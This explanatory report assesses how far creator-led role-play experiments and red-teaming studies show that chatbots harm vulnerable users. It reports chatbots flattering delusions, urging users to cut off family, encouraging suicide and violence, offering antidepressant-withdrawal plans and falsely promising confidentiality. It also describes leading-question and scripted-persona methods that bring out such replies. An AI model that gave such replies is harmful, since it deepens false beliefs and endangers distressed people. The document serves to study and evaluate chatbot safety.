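# Creator-Led Immersive Experiments as Evidence of Psychological Harm from Chatbots

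## What are these experiments, and what could they be evidence of?

A creator-led immersive experiment is a published test in which a video creator or journalist plays a vulnerable user of a chatbot and narrates the result. The performer, who is normally healthy, picks a form of distress to feign or a false belief to profess, then talks to a commercial chatbot in character for hours or weeks. Miller (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber’s Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast* that the American YouTuber Eddy Burback claimed to have been the world's smartest baby in 1996. Some performers also follow the chatbot's advice in the real world, on camera. The published account is edited and usually includes the performer's commentary on how the experience felt.

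The character in such a conversation is a role-played user, a fictional person played by a human who does not hold the beliefs or feel the distress expressed in the messages. Researchers have also used this method. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor* reports that in 2023 a Swiss psychiatric clinic had its own resident physicians and psychologists play patients in chats with ChatGPT, partly to avoid putting real patients at risk. But the clinic's researchers wrote the scenarios and assigned them at random, whereas a creator chooses the character and edits the film.

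Creators can still offer ecological validity, which is how closely a test's conditions match real use. They use the same app as everyone else, and they use it for a long time. Researchers and regulators have two other main ways to study the same problem.

A red-teaming study is a structured test that tries to bring out harmful behaviour from a model and scores the replies against set criteria. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes one in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a delusional person and sent that person's messages to several chatbots. Other teams use a simulated user, whose messages a language model writes from a description of a persona. Wong reported in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that a team at MIT simulated cases because it had no privileged data from the companies. When there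 are too many replies for people to read, researchers can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a rubric. In *Beyond Simulations*, researchers asked four models 30 questions about suicide 100 times each and used an LLM judge to assess all 12,000 answers.

A clinical case report is a clinician's published account of one patient's history, symptoms, treatment and outcome. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman's earlier diagnoses, medication doses, family psychiatric history, sleep loss and the content of her chat logs, as well as the drugs her doctors tried and what happened after she went home. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) adds laboratory tests, passages from the transcript and a statement by the patient. In these cases, the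 clinician meets the patient when they are already ill and has to reconstruct what came before, including conversations that nobody designed as a test.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. For any input x, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply y, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write as π(y | x) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The chatbot draws one reply from this distribution, so it may encourage a belief the first time it receives a message and question that belief the next time. Each reply then becomes part of the input for the next one, so two conversations that open with the same message can diverge widely.

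A model's input includes the latest message and its context, meaning the earlier messages and any stored memory that the model takes into account when it replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of context by giving 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without background on the user. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long personal conversation without a profile added roughly two points, while an equally long exchange about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly. The increase therefore seems to come from personal content rather than length. But the researchers wrote these contexts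 in advance around synthetic personas, so the figures may not apply to someone who talks to one chatbot for three weeks.

It also matters whether the tester uses the chat interface, which is the app or website that ordinary users see, or the API, the programming access through which most studies query the same model. A company can add features to the app that researchers using the API don't encounter, such as stored memory or a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages). It can also change these features overnight. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI noticed problems with a ChatGPT update in April 2025, changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT that Saturday and again on Wednesday would have tested two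 different versions under the same name.

The trouble in that case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit. Training can produce it. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer has it write replies to prompts, scores them with what OpenAI calls reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Shapira and colleagues worked out what this does in an idealised case. The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how hard the training pushes:

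π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y))

Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common whenever agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting replies. When β is small, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is large, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if correcting replies score better on average. If the model was already almost certain to correct the user, there are very few agreeing replies for training to amplify.

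The usual explanation for why rewards favor agreement is that human raters like to hear they are right. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between replies and found that people did prefer the more agreeable reply, but by net margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often clearest where the user had a valid point. They did not train models on these choices, so training could still amplify the preference in the way Shapira and colleagues describe. OpenAI initially attributed the problem with its April update to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

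Delusion reinforcement means treating a delusional premise as true or adding to it, for instance by confirming that the neighbours have bugged the flat and suggesting where to look for the microphones. A chatbot can reply warmly without doing this, for example by telling a frightened user that fear is exhausting, which endorses nothing false.

### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed label

In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis gives the standard definition of psychosis as the presence of delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour or disorganised speech. A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence does not shift. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international diagnostic manual ICD-11 also requires that the belief not be normal in the person's culture. Girgis treats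 conviction as a scale, and an idea is a full delusion only at 100 per cent. Most people hold a few odd ideas with less conviction. On this view, a chatbot does harm by increasing a person's conviction, and a performer who is only pretending has none to begin with.

AI-associated psychosis is the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. The press mostly calls it "AI psychosis", a phrase many psychiatrists object to.

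Their main complaint is that "AI psychosis" sounds like a disease that AI causes, which no one has shown. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told UCSF (2026) that the relationship is a "chicken and egg" problem, which is why the team there chose the word "associated". Others object to the word "psychosis" because the reported cases involve delusions far more than hallucinations or disordered thought. James MacCabe of King's College London told *Wired* in 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name (reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the term "AI-associated delusions".

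John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, complained in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that any case involving AI now gets the label "AI psychosis", which makes it harder to notice the people whom a chatbot may really have made ill. Torous and two co-authors prefer to ask what role the chatbot played. It may be a catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author that helps build a story and pushes the user to act on it, or merely the object of the delusion, as when a person developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. In the last case, Torous says, the illness would probably continue without the chatbot.

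Au Yeung and colleagues worry that the popular label carries stigma and implies a causal claim, but they also think a familiar name could prompt clinicians to ask new patients about chatbots, give researchers a shared definition for counting cases, and put pressure on developers. These are good reasons to have a name, though weaker reasons to have one that asserts a cause.

### Three claims and one video

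Girgis makes three claims that are easily confused but need different kinds of support. The first is that when someone tells a chatbot they are the Messiah and are going to save the world, it can reply, in effect, that they are an extremely special person and that saving the world is quite reasonable. The second is that this "happens a lot of the time". The third, made elsewhere in the interview, is that such reinforcement raises a person's conviction.

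The existence claim is that a chatbot can reply to a self-declared Messiah in this way. One genuine transcript is enough to prove it, at least for that version of the product, on that date, given the earlier messages in the conversation.

The frequency claim is that the chatbot does so at some rate, which needs a denominator. The denominator could be 100 fresh attempts with the same message, or all the conversations in which real users announce that they are the Messiah, and the two rates could be very different. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of 215,712 patients at a Tennessee medical centre, or 0.013 per cent, had notes describing chatbot use that worsened psychosis. That figure measures documented illness among people in mental health care, not how often chatbots flatter users who say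 they are the Messiah. It also misses patients whose clinicians did not record their chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that nobody has good figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively and come to no apparent harm.

The causal claim is that the chatbot's reply made the person worse, and that a different reply would have left them less convinced or kept them out of hospital. Sarma lists three ways heavy use and psychosis could be linked: the use may be a symptom of an illness already under way, it may trigger an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, or it may hasten or worsen an illness the person was already prone to. The same transcript is consistent with all three. Shah and Morrin had pages of their patient's chat and still concluded that they could not determine how much it had contributed, if at all.

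A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the ratio is far above one, the observation is strong evidence for the claim. When it is close to one, the observation was about as likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind. The claim's final probability also depends on how plausible it was before the observation.

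Suppose a creator publishes a video in which a chatbot calls them the Messiah. The video is strong evidence that the chatbot can produce such replies, because otherwise the creator must have forged the footage or edited out what they typed to get the reply, and most creators probably do neither. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot replies this way in most such conversations. A creator who keeps talking until something striking appears, and who would not have published an uneventful conversation, may well end up with the same video whether the reply is common or rare, so the likelihood ratio falls towards one. The ratio is lower still for the claim that such replies deepen real delusions, because the creator never believed they were the Messiah, and the video would look much the same whatever effect the replies have on people who do believe it.

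As a partial exception, the creator's own reaction is evidence about whether weeks of flattery can unsettle a healthy person, although the creator has an interest in having a reaction. Even strong evidence that something can happen is worth less once that is no longer in doubt. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that its update had ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", so another video of the same model would have added little. A video of a newer model that its developer describes as fixed could add a good deal.

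## What have creators and journalists done, and what did they find?

Eddy Burback's *ChatGPT made me delusional*, an hour-long YouTube video from autumn 2025, is probably the best-known creator-led immersive experiment. According to the culture website Boing Boing, Burback had planned a comedy. He also wanted to understand how a chatbot draws someone into a delusion, so he acted one out himself.

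### The smartest baby of 1996

According to Miller, Burback claimed to have been the smartest baby of 1996, able to produce masterpieces and solve complex equations before his first birthday, and ChatGPT enthusiastically agreed after two messages. Janis, Graham and Scherker, in a commentary on the video for The Real News Network, say it took "a few short prompts". In both accounts ChatGPT agreed almost at once, so a long conversation that gradually wore down the model's safeguards cannot explain the agreement.

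ChatGPT then advised Burback to go to the desert, cut off contact with his family and friends, and stop sharing his location with his twin brother. When he suggested that his loved ones did not understand his genius, it encouraged him to withdraw from them. Walker (2025), a viewer who wrote a short note on the video, also titled *ChatGPT made me delusional*, had the impression that ChatGPT was always ready to treat the people closest to Burback as the problem. For someone who is really ill, this may be the most dangerous advice in the video, because family and friends are often the first to notice that something is wrong.

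Burback followed much of the chatbot's advice. He moved to an RV in a remote area, where he ate baby food and wrapped himself in tinfoil, on the theory that this would bring back the genius he had lost by growing up. He also pretended to worship rocks in the desert. Boing Boing mentions a scheme to tap into radio towers and amplify his brainwaves.

The written accounts differ on whether ChatGPT or Burback escalated the story. Boing Boing describes ChatGPT building everything else from a single comic belief, whereas Miller writes that Burback "deliberately fed ChatGPT increasingly absurd claims". If ChatGPT came up with the desert and the baby food in response to one silly remark, it was actively building the delusion. It was still reinforcing a delusion if it only agreed with Burback's increasingly absurd claims, but a less inventive user might never have got as far. Only the full set of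 Burback's messages would show which happened.

None of these writers says whether a transcript was published, how many days the experiment lasted, how many separate conversations it included, or whether the video had a sponsor, so all four facts remain unknown. The number of conversations matters because each reply depends on its context.

Burback's experiment could have lasted anywhere from a couple of weeks to most of the summer. It was under way when OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT in early August 2025, and Burback had finished filming and editing by 3 November, when Boing Boing wrote about the video.

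### When OpenAI changed the model

The change was the launch of GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that OpenAI removed the older models without warning. These included GPT-4o, the model Burback had been using. Some users had grown attached to it and were upset. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4o would come back.

Miller reports that GPT-5 suggested psychological services to Burback, but that users could simply switch back to GPT-4o, the older and more compliant model. (Miller also writes that ChatGPT never suggested Burback might need help, which must refer to GPT-4o alone.) The video therefore contains a small accidental experiment. Psychologists who study one patient at a time sometimes use the same design deliberately, observing behaviour under one condition, changing the condition, and then restoring the original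 to see whether the behaviour changes back.

This has advantages over comparing two creators' videos, because the performer, the character, the app and the absurd backstory all stayed the same. Other people also noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner that week. Language Log's *Baby talk* quotes one user who complained of feeling "like a buddy of mine has been replaced by a customer service representative". A chatbot with that manner may well be quicker to suggest that a user making strange claims talk to someone else.

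But there are other possible explanations. GPT-5 arrived partway through the story, when Burback's claims had presumably become more extreme, and GPT-4o might also have suggested help if it had received the same messages at that point. The return to GPT-4o is therefore more informative, because escalation cannot explain the difference if GPT-4o then went along with claims at least as wild as those that prompted GPT-5 to suggest help. Miller does not describe how GPT-4o responded after the return. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 had access to the earlier conversations. Finally, "GPT-5" was not a single model. thezvi explains in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that it selected models for the user automatically, so a different selection could have produced a different reply.

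Even without these problems, the comparison is small. Suppose each phase counts as one observation, and that GPT-4o did not suggest help, GPT-5 did, and the restored GPT-4o again did not. If both models suggest help at the same rate p, the probability of this sequence is

p(1 − p)²

This probability is at most 4/27, or about 0.15, when p is one third. If GPT-5 always suggests help and GPT-4o never does, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio favouring that extreme difference over the best-fitting equal rate is therefore 27/4, or just under seven, which is useful but moderate evidence. Ten independent conversations in each phase, all with the same pattern, would raise the ratio to about 200 million, so it would help a lot to know how many conversations Burback had.

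The episode makes it fairly likely that a change of model altered how ChatGPT treated a delusional user in August 2025. We cannot tell from it how often GPT-5 suggested help, or whether GPT-5 went along with the delusion while doing so. The episode also shows that a user who disliked the more cautious replies could go back to the old model, which a test of either model alone would miss.

### Caelan Conrad and the companion chatbots

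In 2025 the video journalist Caelan Conrad tested a claim by Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive of the companion app Replika, that its chatbot could "talk people off the ledge". Conrad posed as a suicidal user and talked to a Replika companion for an hour. Conrad then spent another hour talking to a chatbot that was supposedly a licensed cognitive behavioural therapist on Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters for one another.

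Wilkins reports in *AI Therapist Goes Haywire, Urges User to Go on Killing Spree* that the Replika companion told Conrad it wanted them to be happy above anything else. When Conrad said that only being with their family in heaven would make them happy, the companion offered its support. The therapist character could not give a reason against the same plan. It then declared its love for Conrad, endorsed violence against the board that licenses therapists, and encouraged suicide.

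Conrad asked leading questions, first getting the chatbot to agree to a harmless general statement and then asking it to apply that statement to a dangerous case. This is a fair test of a product that claims to help people in crisis, since they may also speak indirectly and a human counsellor should recognise what they mean. The violent part of the Character.AI conversation is harder to generalise from, because few users in distress would propose what Conrad did. The character had complained that the licensing board stood in the way of a romance, but it was Conrad who raised the idea of "getting rid" of the board as a proof of love.

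How much the experiment damages Kuyda's claim depends on what she meant by "could". One bad hour does not contradict the claim that Replika has sometimes helped a suicidal person, but it is a serious problem if she meant that a suicidal person can rely on Replika. The Character.AI conversation produced the most shocking replies, but it has no bearing on her claim. ZME Science cited it as evidence that Replika's reply "wasn't an isolated glitch", which two conversations with two companies' products cannot show. Wilkins offers a better comparison. Researchers at Stanford asked another therapy chatbot a question with a hidden suicidal meaning and got an answer very like one that Replika gave Conrad.

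Neither Wilkins nor ZME Science reports a response from Replika or Character.AI.

### One invented patient and five "therapists"

Consumer groups have used the same method and documented it more fully. In January 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America published *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a test of five Character.AI characters, four of them therapists and one a psychiatrist. A single researcher searched the site for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist" and picked the most used general characters. Each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million recorded interactions, whereas Conrad's therapist had tens of thousands. The researcher used a free account and the default model, and had one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

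The tester played the same user every time, an adult with anxiety and depression who had recently switched antidepressants, still felt dazed and unmotivated, and had lost faith in their psychiatrist. Hengesbach and Winters published this scenario along with the statements the tester was to express, the name and creator of each character, and excerpts from the conversations. They do not present the test as a comprehensive review of companion chatbots.

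Two of the five characters eventually supported the user in coming off the medication and supplied a plan for doing so. The excerpts give message numbers, which make it possible to follow what happened. In the conversation with the character that the report labels Therapist 1:

- At message 48 the user first wondered about stopping the medication. The character asked about side effects and whether the user had told their doctor.
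- Fifteen messages later the user said they just wanted to stop, and the character praised their bravery.
- At message 68 the user asked directly whether stopping was a good idea. The character warned of withdrawal and recommended a doctor's guidance.
- By message 97 it was offering a schedule for reducing the dose.
- By message 115, when the user mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was good for them, it suggested setting professional advice aside.

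The psychiatrist character resisted longer. It advised professional guidance at messages 56 and 92, but by about message 149 it was praising the user's courage and offering to work through a reduction with them.

Hengesbach and Winters conclude that guardrails can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and note that OpenAI has acknowledged the same problem with its own safeguards. The replies did get worse, but length is only one possible reason. The user was also becoming more determined, and by message 64 had thanked Therapist 1 and announced a decision. A simple decline doesn't easily explain the warning at message 68, because it came after the praise. The warning suggests that the safeguards depended partly on how the user put the question. This fits the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that personal content mattered more than length. To separate the two explanations, a tester could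 ask the same question in the same words after ten messages in one conversation and after a hundred in another.

The Therapist 1 conversation also appears to have been public already. Ellen Hengesbach, the report's first author, described a chat with a popular Character.AI character in STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025). It is almost certainly the same conversation, because the persona is the same, the character is also called "Therapist", and the turns come in the same order, including the praise for bravery about 15 messages after the first mention of stopping. Treating the essay and the report as separate findings would count the most striking case twice. Hengesbach writes that one purpose was "to test how far it would go", and she denies that her experience is representative.

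In the January test, the researcher asked all five characters whether they would share what the user told them. All five promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users write. This result is less dramatic but in some ways more solid, because each character gave the false assurance in response to the same plain question, without a long build-up. Five characters on one platform are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but this is closer to evidence about frequency than anything in Burback's or Conrad's videos.

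Hengesbach and Winters also describe Character.AI's existing safeguards against such risks. A notice at the start of a chat with a therapist character warned that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional, but it disappeared once the user began to write. A smaller line telling users to treat everything as fiction stayed on the screen. The company had banned under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Its rules also forbade characters that give medical advice, yet one of the five characters called itself a licensed therapist in its profile, and another called itself a psychiatrist who could diagnose and treat.

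### Two newsroom-style tests with controls

Clinicians have also role-played with chatbots. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark, for example, posed as teenagers. Journalists can also add simple controls. Stephanie Hepburn, who edits the mental health publication CrisisTalk, gave the same suicidal statements, some explicit and some only implied, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a Character.AI companion. She reports in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log* that Claude and Gemini consistently offered crisis resources.

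ChatGPT responded differently depending on whether Hepburn typed or spoke. She first used voice mode to get lively audio for her podcast, then typed the same questions into a separate chat. The text version gave the current number for the American crisis line. The voice version gave no resources, even after explicit statements, until she asked whether it should be giving them. It then gave the line's older number, which still works but is harder to remember.

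This comparison was also accidental, but it is cleaner than Burback's because the questions were identical and the difference appeared at the start, before either conversation had grown long. Hepburn ran only one chat in each mode, so chance may account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who checks a creator's voice conversation by typing may get different results. Miller mentions that Burback's video also features ChatGPT's lifelike voice mode, so typed messages might not reproduce what Burback heard.

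Hepburn emailed all four companies, and two replied. OpenAI's spokesperson told her that voice and text both used GPT-4o, but that the same question may get different answers. That is true of any system that draws its replies at random, but it does not explain why text offered help consistently and voice did not.

Character.AI's answer was more informative. Its spokesperson said that characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and mentioned the company's partnerships with mental health services. Hepburn needed several clicks to reach those services from the chat. The spokesperson also explained that the extra warning against relying on professional advice appears when a character's name contains a word such as "therapist" or "doctor", regardless of what is said in the conversation. A character with an ordinary first name could therefore act as a therapist without triggering the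 warning. The company's reply was more useful than the role-play here, because outsiders would have needed many trials to work out that rule.

Hepburn disclosed that she belongs to a class action against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over the use of pirated books. Claude was one of the two chatbots that did well in her test, so there is no sign that the lawsuit biased her against it.

McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* describes how a science communicator in Montreal tried a different kind of control in April 2026. He reused messages that researchers in London had published, in which a user hints at a growing delusion and moves towards a dangerous act without stating it openly. The researchers had found Claude Sonnet 4 the least harmful of eight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most harmful. He gave the same messages to newer versions of both.

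Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped before the end of the script, told him not to act on his plan, and urged him to contact a crisis line and someone he knew. Gemini 3, in its Fast mode, continued to the end. It also gave practical help when he added an even more alarming message of his own. He reports that neither company replied.

He ran the test once per model, and the article shows only a condensed screenshot of the Gemini exchange. But the messages came from a published study, so other people can send them again. Using them also gave him less freedom to steer the conversation than Burback or Conrad had, at least until he added a line of his own. The Gemini result shows that a newer model could still fail on a scenario that researchers had already made public.

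Some staged conversations with chatbots don't belong in this group. In *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, Sandlin (2026) recommends the videos of Husk IRL, a YouTuber who asks ChatGPT for help in stressful situations such as being pulled over by the police. These comedies about incompetence may reveal faults in the product, but Husk IRL does not play someone who is mentally ill, so they offer little evidence about how ChatGPT treats such a person.

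### How long the experiments lasted

Most of these tests were short. Conrad spent an hour with each chatbot, and Hengesbach spent two hours with hers. Hepburn talked to four chatbots for hours in total, and the borrowed script was only about a dozen messages long. Of the five tests, only Burback's may have lasted weeks, but nobody has documented its length.

By contrast, Janis and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours in just under a month, 150 times as long as Hengesbach's conversation, and became convinced that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula. The short tests can catch a chatbot that gives dangerous replies within an afternoon, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens on the twentieth day, when the chatbot may have stored memories of the user and the user may have stopped sleeping or seeing friends.

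| Experiment | Persona | Product | Duration | Material disclosed | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burback, 2025 | Former "smartest baby" whose family does not understand him | ChatGPT (GPT-4o, briefly GPT-5) | Unknown; spanned the August model change | Hour-long edited video; transcripts and sponsorship unknown | None reported |
| Conrad, 2025 | Suicidal user who wants to join family in heaven | Replika; Character.AI "therapist" | About one hour each | Video essay | None reported |
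| Hengesbach and Winters, 2026 | Adult unhappy with antidepressants and psychiatrist | Five Character.AI characters | Roughly 100–200 messages each; one chat probably two hours | Scenario, character names, excerpts with message numbers | Existing safeguards described; no reply quoted |
| Hepburn | User making explicit and implied suicidal statements | ChatGPT (voice and text), Claude, Gemini, Character.AI | Hours in total | Podcast episodes; conflict of interest stated | OpenAI and Character.AI replied |
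| McGill Office for Science and Society, 2026 | User with a growing delusion, from a published script | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3 Fast | About a dozen messages | Source of script, test date, condensed screenshot | None reported |

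## How do red-teaming studies test the same behaviour?

Like creators' videos, red-teaming studies often start with someone inventing a troubled user. But a researcher who planned 60 questions has to account for every answer, including the dull ones.

Researchers start with the personas, and usually want several to cover different illnesses or requests. They can invent them, adapt them from press reports or base them on clinical records. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) derived 3,096 patient profiles from 516 psychotherapy cases.

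A red-teaming study also needs a source for the user's messages. A researcher can improvise in character, as Burback did, which keeps the conversation natural but means that no two chatbots receive the same messages. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, but those messages may ignore what the chatbot has just written. A language model can also play the user. *AI Induced Psychosis* describes an early test of this sort, Spiral-Bench, in which a model called Kimi-K2 plays an overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) test models on real people's transcripts instead of inventing a user.

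The researchers run the conversations, mostly through the API, although Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the chat interface in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. An LLM judge or human raters then score the replies, and the researchers report how often each model failed and how uncertain that figure is.

### Three teenagers and ten chatbots

The study most like Conrad's video is *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025), in which a psychiatrist posed as three teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Replika and two therapist characters on Character.AI. One teenager was a 15-year-old girl with depression who had stopped going to school and talked only to her AI friends. The others were a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law.

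Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two plans that Clark expected any competent clinician to oppose, such as trying cocaine, taking a knife to school or going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. The chats lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive, pressed them for a clear answer, and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, or 32 per cent. The paper's two tables each total 20, apparently because the text leaves out one endorsement by a companion bot, but the rate is about a third either way. Treating the 60 answers as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 46 per cent, but the same ten chatbots answered the same six questions, so the answers were not independent and the real uncertainty is harder to state.

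The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Nine of the ten chatbots supported the girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, and none supported cocaine use. Without the bedroom plan, the rate drops to 11 out of 50, or 22 per cent. A creator who filmed only the bedroom conversation would have seen almost every chatbot agree.

The girl also said she wanted to cross over and join her AI friends "in eternity". Three chatbots supported this wish, including Replika, which also supported Conrad's wish to be with family in heaven. Clark was not sure that the three had recognised the euphemism for suicide. Still, two people playing different characters got a similar failure from the same product, so Conrad's leading questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

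Clark seems to have chosen the chatbots, written the scenarios, played the teenagers and scored the replies alone, with the same freedom a creator has. But Clark published the six plans and the scoring rule, and readers can see the refusals as well as the endorsements.

### One conversation, five models

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a single role-played conversation to test five models. In September 2025 a researcher opened the ordinary ChatGPT app and played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team had planned Lee's character and the themes using published cases and advice from psychiatrists, but the researcher improvised the messages. Over 116 turns ChatGPT, then running GPT-5 Instant, took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious, and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

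In Burback's video, GPT-5 suggested psychological services. But in this conversation, which took place within weeks of the model's launch, a version of GPT-5 went along with Lee throughout. Burback's result was therefore not a reliable sign that GPT-5 would resist a delusion.

The researchers then sent the conversation to five models through the API. They tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, adding a new message from Lee each time. They didn't tell the model that another model had written Anima's replies, so it continued as if they were its own. Twelve messages were used at all three lengths and four only after the full conversation, giving 200 replies in total. In one message Lee plans to stop taking psychiatric medication, in another to cut off family, and in another to hide the beliefs from a psychiatrist.

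Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI's inner life. The safety score averages the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern for Lee, recommending outside help, and trying to calm the conversation. Raters agreed well on the replies that several people scored, but one person alone scored 135 of the 195 replies in the analysis.

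| Model | Mean risk (0–3) | Mean safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Chance could easily explain the order within the top three and within the bottom two, but the gap between the two groups is much too large for that. A creator who tried Lee's story on GPT-5.2 would probably have found little alarming material to film, while one who used Grok might have concluded that all chatbots are dangerous.

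The effect of a longer conversation also depended on the model. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Hengesbach and Winters suspected the same decline in their Character.AI chats. But GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns, and Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 before falling to 2.47. These two models used the history as evidence that Lee was unwell. GPT-5.2 quoted one of Lee's earlier remarks as a warning sign, and Claude apologised for what Anima had written. Grok's risk score was already 1.65 with no history, which resembles how quickly ChatGPT agreed with Burback. Lee's messages became stranger as the conversation grew longer, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

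Burback's chatbot encouraged isolation, and the riskier models did the same with Lee. When Lee opened a conversation by proposing to cut off the family, Grok supplied a procedure that included changing phone numbers and, if necessary, moving house. After 50 turns, Gemini advised Lee to treat family dinners as a chance to collect data. The safer models also had lapses. After the full conversation, Claude told Lee that the awakening was real, though it argued against recruiting followers.

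However, all five models told Lee to consult the prescriber about medication, whereas two of the five Character.AI characters in Hengesbach and Winters's test eventually supplied a plan for stopping it. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models on this situation after bad press. If so, publicity can lead developers to fix the exact failure shown in a video but leave similar ones in place.

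The raters scored flattery separately, and it was a poor guide to danger. All five models gave little praise, and several of the most harmful replies contained none. A model could accept the simulation as real and continue from there. Someone looking for gushing compliments in a creator's transcript may miss such replies.

None of this directly tests the GPT-4o that Burback used. Nicholls and colleagues chose the original version from May 2024, before the updates that made it more sycophantic. Because every model was given Anima's words, the scores also do not show whether the conversation would have got that far with Claude or GPT-5.2. They do show that a model can recover from a very bad start. Nicholls told 404 Media that this makes it reasonable to hold the companies to a higher standard.

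### What repetition buys

Nicholls and colleagues collected a single reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message. One good reply proves very little about how often a model fails. Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

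(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 60 clean conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 5 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300. Very small samples need the exact formula, which gives a bound of 63 per cent after three clean conversations and 95 per cent after one.

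Even 5 per cent could be a lot of people. According to Nicholls and colleagues, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people. If each had one conversation and 5 per cent of those conversations went wrong, more than 30,000 would go wrong in total.

The rule applies only to independent runs. Sixty messages in one conversation don't count as sixty runs, because each reply depends on the ones before it. Sixty conversations with Lee would also reveal little about a user with different beliefs, or about next month's version of the model.

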